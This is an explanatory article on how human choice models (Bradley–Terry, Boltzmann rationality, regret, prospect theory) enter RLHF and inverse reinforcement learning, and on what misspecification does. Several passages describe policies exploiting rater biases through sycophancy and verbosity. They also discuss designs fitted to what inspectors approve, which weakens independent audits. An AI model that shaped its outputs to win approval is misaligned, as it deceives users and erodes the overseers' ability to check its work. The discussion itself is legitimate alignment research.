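# Explicit, learned and emergent models of humans in alignment training methods

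## What is a model of a human, and where can one sit in a training method?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. It suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognize but hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, for example, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. The technique became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, describes RLHF as one part of post-training, a longer process that also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Within that process, RLHF deals mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

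Any such method uses human judgments to change an AI system, and in doing so it incorporates assumptions and information about the people who made those judgments. A human model is any part of a training method or trained system that represents how people choose, judge or behave. It need not look like a psychological theory, and it can be as small as one line in a loss function (the quantity that training reduces) or as large as a neural network with billions of weights.

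### One pipeline, in order

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and indicated which clip they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for a backflip by hand, but about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach one.

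*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) has the version for language that is easiest to follow. It describes how models were trained at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. One post came from a 20-year-old who wanted tips for a first date at the beach. The process for a post like that runs as follows.

1. The policy, which is the system in training, writes candidate summaries. It starts out as a language model that has already practiced on human-written summaries. The researchers mixed in candidates from other sources, such as the original poster's own summary.
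2. A rater, meaning a person who gives verdicts, reads two candidates and picks the better one. The team released 64,832 such comparisons.
3. The researchers fit a reward model to the picks. They take a copy of the practiced language model, attach an output that produces a single number, and adjust the weights so that the summaries people picked score higher than the ones they passed over.
4. The policy trains against the reward model. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights toward summaries that score well. No person looks at these summaries. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, partly because the scores become unreliable on text unlike anything in the comparisons.

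After that the team can collect fresh comparisons on the new policy's output and go around again.

The fitting step needs a closer look. For a post x, a picked summary y₁ and a rejected summary y₂, the loss on one comparison is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the picked summary scores 2 points higher, σ gives about 0.88 and the loss is small, about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward the order the rater chose.

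*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the same recipe from summaries to instructions in general, and its InstructGPT models made the recipe standard. The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded many pairs. Lambert still treats this loss as the canonical way to fit a reward model, although post-training recipes have since added many stages and an AI system now often supplies the judgments. Here, "grader" means any process, human or automated, that scores outputs in training.

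### Three places for a human model

One human model appears explicitly in the loss above. It is a stated choice model, in which the designers write down a formula that gives the probability of a human choice from the values of the options. Here that formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a generative model of the labeler's answers, meaning an account of how those answers come about.

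Christiano and colleagues were unusually explicit about their model of how raters choose. They assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the comparison. Under that assumption, the rater picks the clip with the higher reward only 95 percent of the time even for the most lopsided pair, since half the random answers are right by luck. In a footnote, they note a less obvious assumption. The formula adds up reward over a clip without weighting early moments against late ones, which assumes that the rater doesn't care when things happen. So even an explicit choice model can contain assumptions about people that result from what its designers left out.

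The formula is used only during fitting. The policy then trains on the raw scores, without converting them back into probabilities of a human choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that this change of use, from predicting comparisons to training an agent, can lead to worse policies than the fit would suggest.

The fitting produces the reward model, a neural network that predicts human verdicts and scores outputs. People often describe its score as a measure of quality, while Christiano and colleagues describe reward as a latent factor that explains the human's judgments. Both descriptions fit the score as long as raters reliably pick the better answer. When raters make consistent mistakes, the two descriptions no longer agree, and the loss favors a network that predicts the raters' choices over one that measures quality.

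A reward model also depends on whose preferences it is fitted to. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, fitted reward models on four groups and tested them on the one left out. The models predicted the preferences of labelers they had been fitted to 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the left-out labelers 69.6 percent of the time. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, which left little room for better prediction. The small drop suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences these contractors shared. But all the contractors had gone through the same hiring and screening, and the paper states that the procedure aligns the language model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" at large.

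The last place a human model can sit is the policy itself, where it can emerge without anyone writing it in or deliberately fitting it to data. Training reinforces whatever raises the score. If raters tend to favor answers that are long, confident, or in agreement with them, a policy that exploits those tendencies will outscore one that does not. An emergent model of judges is the information about its judges that a policy acquires, or puts to use, because it is optimized against their verdicts. The definition includes "puts to use" because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing before RLHF begins. It may already contain plenty of information about what flatters people, and RLHF may only reward using it.

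This is the hardest of the human models to identify. Lambert lists verbosity, over-apologizing and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy) among the signs of too much optimization in early chat models. This behavior is equally consistent with a policy that represents its raters internally and with one that has no such representation and simply learned to write long, agreeable answers because they scored well.

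Robotics had a similar division before anyone applied it to chatbots. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz et al., 2019) compares three ways for a self-driving car to deal with a human driver in the next lane. The car could assume that the driver maximizes some reward function and estimate that function's weights. It could fit a neural network to the driver's past actions without assuming anything about motives. Or it could learn to drive by trial and error with no separate model of the driver, in which case it "implicitly learns what it needs to know about the world". In simulation, a correct assumption about the driver greatly reduced the data the car needed, while a network fitted only to data collected in advance failed to improve with more of it. This shows why a designer might write a formula about people into a method, but the size of the advantage may not carry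 over, because the "human" was itself a program and there was only one driving task.

The options were alternatives in the car example, but RLHF uses them together. InstructGPT had a choice formula in its loss, a reward model with 6 billion weights trained by minimizing that loss, and policies with up to 175 billion weights trained on the reward model's scores. If the formula misrepresents how people choose, the scores can be wrong too, and the policy is then trained on those errors. Removing one human model from a method may also leave the others in place.

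### Why it matters whether a system models people

The best-known argument for being wary of human models is in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures that stand in for it, such as approval or what looks good to someone with limited time, and argue that human models capture the procedures. Their example is a machine-learned model that accurately predicts yes-or-no approval, which is very nearly what a reward model is.

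They ask us to suppose that we have built a very capable AI system and want it to design a new city's mass transit system. We are not sure the AI is safe, so we run it in isolation, first on made-up city data and then on stranger made-up data. We inspect the designs, which look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. We then have to decide whether to build one.

Kumar and Garrabrant think that how much we learn from inspecting a system's design depends a lot on whether the system models humans. If the system contains knowledge about transit but none about humans, a design that looks good to us probably is good, because there is no other obvious reason it would look good to us. If the system also models our approval, the design may be fitted partly to the task and partly to what inspectors approve of, and the inspectors can't tell how much of each because they have only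 their own judgment to go by. In the limiting case, where the system produces only designs that inspectors will approve, approval gives no information about whether a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as human modeling raising the mutual information between the system's outputs and the process that checks them, which makes the check less independent.

They compare it to an exam. When a student studies the material, their score is fairly good evidence of what they know. When a student studies past tests, which correspond to human models in this comparison, the score mostly reflects skill at passing tests, and the higher it is, the less it reveals about their knowledge of the material.

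Leaving human models out does not remove the problem, because engineers who reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again are also slowly selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization and consider it much weaker than optimization inside the system, which uses the human model far more often. RLHF is the stronger kind, because every training step on the policy uses a score that stands in for human approval.

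RLHF experiments suggest that human evaluation can catch some of a reward model's mistakes but may miss others. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with increasing optimization against one reward model, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization helped, but with more, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, until its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is a small version of the exam problem, but here the human check worked because the policy had overfitted to mistakes that the labelers did not share with the reward model. The worry about independence applies to mistakes that they do share. Ouyang and colleagues partly guarded against these by hiring new labelers who had produced no training data, and who preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor at about the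 same rate as the original labelers. A new panel can reveal overfitting to the quirks of particular contractors, but not a weakness common to both panels, such as a liking for confident prose.

The transit example also favors the argument, because an engineer can measure travel times and breakdowns without asking for anybody's opinion. There is no such measurement for advice about a first date at the beach, and it's hard to see what would make an answer good apart from what people think of it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this, saying that their arguments are not meant to be decisive and that it is unclear how to get useful behavior from a system with no access to what people want. They also worry that a bug in a system full of information about human values could do worse damage than the same bug elsewhere, including manipulation and threats by outsiders against those values. Their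 remaining concerns are that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself deserve moral consideration, and that predicting people might produce agent-like subsystems with aims of their own.

### What counts as an audit, and what counts as removal

Kumar and Garrabrant use "audit" for an inspection of a system's outputs. One can also audit the human model itself by finding out what it implies about people, whether that is true, and whether the system relies on it. For example, the 10 percent assumption of Christiano and colleagues is explicit, so one can read what it implies directly. To test whether it is true, one could show raters pairs of clips with an obvious winner and count how often they choose the loser, which should be 5 percent of the time if the assumption holds. To test whether the system relies on it, one could refit the reward model with a different error rate, retrain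 the policy and look for a change in behavior.

Whether a model of a human is accurate is a separate question from whether a system uses it, since a system can constantly use a false model or leave an accurate one unused. The work needed to answer these questions also differs greatly between a reward model and a policy. Nobody can tell what a reward model has learned by reading its weights, so an auditor has to give it texts and observe the scores. With a policy, the auditor must first establish that it contains a model of the judges.

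Removal is the more slippery word, because it has three senses:

- The information is absent. Nothing in the system reflects how its judges choose, so there is nothing to recover. This is very demanding. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles leak something about the people who designed them.
- The representation is absent. Traces of the judges' tastes may survive in the system's habits, but no internal state stands for what the judges like.
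- The representation is present but unused. The system encodes what its judges like, and its outputs would be the same if it did not.

Which sense matters depends on the argument. The argument about independent checks concerns outputs, so a representation that has no influence on them doesn't make a check less independent. The argument about bugs concerns what the system contains, so even an unused representation is a hazard, because a fault might put it to use. Even if a system has no representation of humans, a check on its outputs may not be independent. For example, a policy with no representation of a rater may write long, confident answers only because such answers once won comparisons, and its outputs are still fitted to the people who will inspect them.

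## What does a stated choice model say about people?

The choice formula in a reward model's loss is much older than reward models. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to arrive at it.

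Bradley became interested in paired comparisons through taste tests. Bradley explains in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that it helps to ask about only two samples at a time, because taste has no natural unit and tasters tire quickly. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that, at least in some domains, people could compare two clips more easily than give an absolute score.

In the 1952 version, every item i has a positive number wᵢ, its worth, and

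P(i chosen over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons in all. The fitted worths are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. From these, the model predicts that tasters choose version 2 over version 1 about 83 percent of the time, and they did so in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80 percent. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but the model predicts that tasters would choose version 3 in 62 percent of such comparisons. It can predict choices for untested pairs because it places all the items on a single scale. A reward model depends on this because no rater has seen most of the outputs it scores.

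### From Luce's axiom to the Boltzmann rule

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from a general principle about choice. Let T be a full menu and S a shorter menu drawn from it. Luce's choice axiom is

P(i chosen from S) = P(i chosen from T) / (sum of P(k chosen from T) over every k in S)

Luce's choice axiom implies that when some items leave the menu, the rest keep their relative odds. Suppose a diner orders fish 40 percent of the time, pasta 40 percent and steak 20 percent. If the kitchen runs out of pasta, the diner would order fish 40/60, or about 67 percent, of the time. The Bradley-Terry model is the case of a menu with two items, where each item's worth is its probability of being chosen from the full menu.

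Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions. Hamilton and colleagues note that he expected complex decisions to depend on how people group the options as they decide. Choosing between two long answers about tax law seems more like a complex decision.

The Boltzmann rule takes its name from physics and replaces worth with the exponential of a reward r:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / (sum of exp(β r(c′)) over every option c′)

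The parameter β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person becomes almost certain to choose the best option. Someone who follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational.

The rule entered AI largely through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behavior. People don't behave perfectly, so the method must account for their errors. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used an expert's actions as evidence to calculate the probability of each possible reward function. Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived an exponential rule differently, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Because infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behavior, their method finds the most random distribution over paths that matches the expert's average behavior on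 chosen features. This distribution has the exponential form.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a more psychological justification for the Boltzmann rule. If we assume only that a person settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best, the rule follows, and a wider margin means a lower β.

### Two options, worked through

With only two options, a and b, the rule is

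P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / [exp(β r(a)) + exp(β r(b))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β r(a)) gives

P(a) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β (r(a) − r(b)))] = σ( β (r(a) − r(b)) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with worth equal to exp(β r). Setting β = 1 gives the expression inside the reward model's loss.

If option a has value 1 and option b has value 0, the person picks a with probability σ(1), about 73 percent, at β = 1 and σ(2), about 88 percent, at β = 2. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, which lowers the 73 percent at β = 1 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71 percent.

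| Difference in value | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 1, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 84% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% | 94% |

Assuming that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time has little effect unless two clips' scores are far apart. If the scores differ by 10 points, the plain formula gives a rater about 1 chance in 22,000 of picking the worse clip. A single careless click then adds 10 to the loss, and fitting the model will distort other scores to reduce it. With the 10 percent assumption, the same click has a probability of 5 percent and adds only about 3.

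To fit rewards, researchers look for the scores that make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. If the rater in comparison n picked yₙ⁺ over yₙ⁻ for prompt xₙ, the likelihood is a product over all the comparisons:

L(r) = ∏ₙ σ( β [ r(xₙ, yₙ⁺) − r(xₙ, yₙ⁻) ] )

Taking the negative logarithm of the likelihood turns the product into a sum of the familiar losses, so minimizing the loss maximizes the likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Raters sometimes judge two clips to be tied. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a pick for each clip and dropped pairs that the rater could not compare.

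The formula measures the strength of a preference by how often people go against it. If 73 of 100 raters prefer the first of two summaries, the best-fitting difference between their scores at β = 1 is almost exactly 1 point. If all 100 prefer it, no finite difference fits best, because a larger difference always fits slightly better.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that if people never err, their preferences can lack information an agent needs to choose well. In the paper's example, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, an error-free judge of outcomes prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so the agent can't learn from those preferences whether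 to gamble.

### Why β and the scale of reward cannot be separated

β and r appear in the formula only as a product. Suppose that one rater sees a 1-point difference between two answers and has β = 2, while another sees a 2-point difference and has β = 1. Both pick the better answer 88 percent of the time. No number of choices can separate a careful person with a mild preference from a careless person with a strong one.

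Designers therefore fix one of the two by convention. Knox and colleagues mostly leave β out, because rescaling the rewards has the same effect. The standard reward-model loss implicitly sets β to 1, which in effect makes one point of reward the gap at which raters choose the better answer 73 percent of the time. Researchers who simulate raters must choose β themselves. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tunes it until about 95 percent of the simulated answers agree with the reward.

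The zero point is arbitrary too, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that, with language models, this amount can differ for each prompt without changing the likelihood. So if the reward model gives 3 to a summary of the beach-date post and 1 to a summary of another post, those scores alone don't show that the first summary is better.

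Adding the same number of points to every step doesn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length, but in some tasks it greatly changes which behavior is best. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If every step is worth 2 points more, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, so it scores highest by never reaching the goal.

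### What the formula implies about raters

Using the Bradley–Terry model on a pool of raters commits the designers to at least four claims.

- All the raters share one value scale. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper already had data that strained this claim. Two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, tasting each pair five times. From the worths that Bradley reports, the first judge would pick diet 3 over diet 1 about 90 percent of the time, and the second would pick diet 1 over diet 3 about 76 percent of the time. If we pool their verdicts, the formula gives diet 3 a 57 percent chance, which describes neither judge.
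- Errors depend only on the difference in value. A rater is exactly as reliable on two mathematical proofs as on two limericks, provided that the gap in quality is the same.
- Other options make no difference. InstructGPT's labelers ranked whole batches of answers, but the loss handled each pair as if the labeler had seen only those two.
- Raters have no systematic bias. The better answer always has more than a 50 percent chance, so mistakes wash out as verdicts accumulate. If raters consistently favor long answers, the formula can account for this only by treating length as something they value.

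The last claim matters most for AI training, much more than the exact shape of the curve. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses normally distributed errors instead of logistic ones, and Bradley found that the two models give very similar results in practice.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) goes further and argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. It proposes ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as a substitute and compares the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups. But the reinforcement learning step maximizes an average score, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too. Widening the gap in score between a good answer and an excellent one makes it worth risking more bad answers to get the excellent one.

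### Rival claims about what people are doing

Knox and colleagues dispute what raters look at when they judge a clip of behavior. The usual formula adds up the reward within the clip. They propose that people instead judge how far the behavior fell short of the best available, which they call regret:

regret(clip) = V(start) − [ reward in the clip + V(end) ]

P(clip 1 chosen over clip 2) = σ( regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1) )

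V is the most reward an agent could still collect from a given position, and the first formula assumes that chance plays no part. Take an agent that is five steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total -2 points, so the summed-reward formula predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either. The regret formula gives the first clip a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so it predicts that a rater will prefer the first 98 percent of the time.

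To compare the formulas, the researchers taught 50 people what each event was worth in dollars in a game about a delivery van on a grid, then collected 1,812 preferences from them. The summed-reward formula gave people's choices a typical probability of 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The regret formula did modestly better, at 57 percent. These percentages are converted from the reported losses of 0.62 and 0.57. The regret formula also requires people to recognize good play, which is difficult outside their expertise. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or the wording of the interface can influence which they judge.

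This dispute has less effect on the training procedure for language models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the predominant method for fine-tuning them follows from either assumption about the rater.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object to how the standard rule treats errors. Their example is a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter has taken route A four days in a row. If we already know that the commuter wants a short trip, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B for day five with high confidence, because it makes every day's error a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole ways of acting instead of single trips:

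P(way of acting) ∝ exp( β × expected total reward from acting that way )

After four days of route A, most of the probability has moved to ways of acting that include route A, so the prediction changes. The researchers tested the idea on people playing the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Their model predicted players far better than the Boltzmann rule did, and about as well as a network trained on much more human data. However, there are vastly more ways of acting than actions, so they needed a neural network to approximate the distribution. They also assumed the players' reward was known, whereas RLHF has to infer it. When the reward is unknown, a consistent habit can look the same as a consistent preference.

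Jeon and colleagues extend the Boltzmann rule to behavior that doesn't look like a choice. Their method needs the set of options the person could have taken and a "grounding function" that translates each option into robot behavior, so that the option has a reward.

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors shown | That behavior |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | That path |
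| Off switch | Pressing it, or doing nothing | The robot's path up to that moment and then standing still, or its full path |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected |
| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | A random pick among the behaviors that fit the words |

Someone who turns a robot off thus shows that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do. But nobody observes which options the person considered, so if the designers assume a wider set than the person had in mind, they draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible act. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

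A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer raises this difficulty, because the rater must have compared the answer with something. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) takes its model of that comparison from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. In the 1992 version, with typical parameters estimated from choices about money, a gain of z has value z^0.88 and a loss of z has value −2.25 × z^0.88. Gaining 10 is then worth about 7.6, and losing 10 about −17.

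The name of the method is short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It trains a policy directly on answers labeled good or bad, as follows.

1. For each answer, compute s, the logarithm of the policy's probability of giving that answer divided by the starting model's probability. This stands in for the amount of money.
2. Estimate the reference point z₀, which is the average of s over the policy's own answers.
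3. A good answer has value λ_D σ(k(s − z₀)) and a bad one has value λ_U σ(k(z₀ − s)), where k sets how fast the value levels off and the λs are weights.
4. The loss is the weight minus the value, so training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the reference point.

Ethayarajh and colleagues kept little of the original psychology beyond the reference point and a value that levels off in both directions. They replaced the 1992 curve with a logistic one because the exponent made training unstable. Both weights are 1 by default, which removes loss aversion, the theory's best-known feature. For most tasks they even recommend weighting good answers slightly more than bad ones, once any imbalance in the data has been corrected. Because the value levels off, an answer that looks badly mislabeled has almost no influence on training, an effect similar to that of the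 10 percent assumption.

The method matched or beat direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Replacing the curved value function with a straight line lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 52.6 to 6.1. This is good evidence that the curve helps training, but weak evidence about how people judge text, because the problems have fixed answers and are scored without human judgment.

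### Which forms are in use in 2025 and 2026

The older formulas still dominate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, from January 2025, describes summed reward as the most common preference model, even though the regret formula fit human data better. It attributes summed reward's continuing appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research that already builds on it. *From Approximation to Emergence*, from July 2026, still presents Bradley–Terry as the classical model for preference data, but advises treating it as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

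Inverse reinforcement learning has changed just as little. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most algorithms assume the demonstrator is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or a close variant of Boltzmann-rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the exponential rule as its standard baseline for learning from several people of unequal skill. In that baseline, the designers set each person's β in advance, according to how far from optimal they declare that person to be. β has no absolute scale, but the demonstrators share one reward, so the ratios between their βs determine whose behavior counts as better evidence.

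*MR-Align* (2025) adapts the prospect-theory loss to make reasoning models more factual, and cites the loss's robustness when good and bad labels are unequal in number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) generalizes Bradley–Terry by treating the quality of an answer as a probability distribution instead of a single number. This gives the 1952 Bradley–Terry formula as a special case, under particular assumptions about those distributions.

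## What happens when the stated model is wrong, and can data reveal the error?

People's behavior alone may not reveal whether a stated choice model is wrong, because behavior depends on both values and biases, and an observer sees only the behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would conclude that the student wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. But the behavior also fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

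### The same behavior fits opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this ambiguity into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns values into behavior, biases included. A pair fits the observed behavior π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. Even then, at least three absurd pairs fit any behavior whatsoever:

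- A perfectly rational person who values exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action the person takes in each situation and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- A perfectly anti-rational person with the opposite values. Every reward has its sign reversed, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- A person who values nothing. The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces the same behavior whatever the reward.

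On these readings, the student missed the deadline because they wanted to, because they dreaded missing it and always do what they dread, or for no reason connected with their values.

The usual way to rule out absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that preferring simplicity does not help. If we had a program for the sensible account of the student, we could run it to get the student's behavior, then add a few lines that wrap this behavior in one of the absurd pairs. The absurd program is therefore never much longer than the sensible one, or than the program for any other pair that fits the behavior. Reversing the signs of both the values and the planner also takes only a few lines, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact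 opposite.

The proof needs a "reasonable" programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. The proof also shows only that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible pair is much more complex, which would make simplicity favor the wrong answer. They don't prove that it is, but argue that it must contain a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include the strength of the effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

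The sign problem is already present in the reward model's loss. If we reverse the signs of both β and r, the probability of every choice stays the same:

σ( (−β) × [ (−r(a)) − (−r(b)) ] ) = σ( β × [ r(a) − r(b) ] )

A negative β describes raters who tend to pick what they like less. Designers never consider this possibility, though no set of comparisons gave them grounds to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann call premises such as "β is not negative" normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people value or what counts as rational that observation alone can't supply. They point out that people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so people must share many such assumptions.

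Data can still reveal some errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply. If raters choose A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, they should choose A over C at 6 to 1, and if they don't, the formula has the wrong form. Comparisons can't reveal whether raters who favor long answers prefer length itself or mistake it for quality. Finding that out requires independent knowledge of which answer is better. Knox and colleagues had this knowledge in their delivery-van experiment because they told people what each event was worth. Testing the 10 percent assumption by counting errors on clips with an obvious winner also requires it.

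### How much harm a wrong model does

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases to compare inferred values with the true ones. They altered the standard equation for planning ahead, one part at a time. For example, they shortened the planning horizon to simulate a myopic person and inflated the chances of good outcomes to simulate an optimist. They then inferred each person's values from behavior, using either the correct model of the bias or the assumption that the person was Boltzmann-rational. The Boltzmann assumption could make the inferred values less accurate than the initial guess made before seeing any behavior.

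One of their examples is a small grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A myopic person heads for the bottom reward because it is the only one within their horizon. A Boltzmann-rational person would go there only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice therefore infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller, no matter how large the top reward actually is.

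In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength gave much better inferences than the Boltzmann assumption. For myopic people, even a model with the wrong variety of myopia gave much better inferences than the Boltzmann assumption.

A biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much they valued speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake if they valued speed enough. Guessing among the four candidate reward functions would give the true one a 25 percent chance. That chance stayed at about 25 percent after watching the far-sighted driver, but rose to about 50 percent after watching the short-sighted one. (These figures are converted from the reported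 losses.) However, Chan and colleagues knew the bias exactly because they had programmed it, and nobody knows a real rater's biases that exactly.

Any model of real people will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred values, but that under certain assumptions the resulting errors stay small.

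For any dataset of continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any assumed model, there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible error. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by changing the behavior only at the exact actions that appear in the dataset. They think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the person would almost never choose even a very slightly different steering angle.

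The good news is a bound for better-behaved people:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the assumed model's probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving the error in the model also halves the limit on the error in the reward. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it must not become more attractive again as the reward grows further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues admit that a simple navigation problem can violate the condition. But in their experiments, which included a lunar-landing game and demonstrations by real people, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the reward.

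### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask exactly which errors leave the conclusions intact when data is unlimited. They use two standards. The weaker one is that the inferred reward has the same best ways of acting as the true reward. The stronger one is that it ranks all ways of acting in the same order. For a method that assumes Boltzmann choice, the answers are:

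| Error in the assumed model | Best ways of acting | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | Recovered | Recovered |
| Wrong odds of various mistakes, but the best action is still the likeliest | Recovered | Not guaranteed |
| A bias makes a worse action the likeliest | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Wrong rate at which people discount the future | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Wrong account of what actions lead to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

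This is still better than assuming that people are perfectly rational, which allows for no error. The first row is reassuring for designers, who have to fix β by convention.

The 2023 paper left open how bad the failures are, though its authors suspected that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all ways of acting identically. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, no method of this kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two rewards are nearly unrelated. The same holds for errors about the effects of actions.

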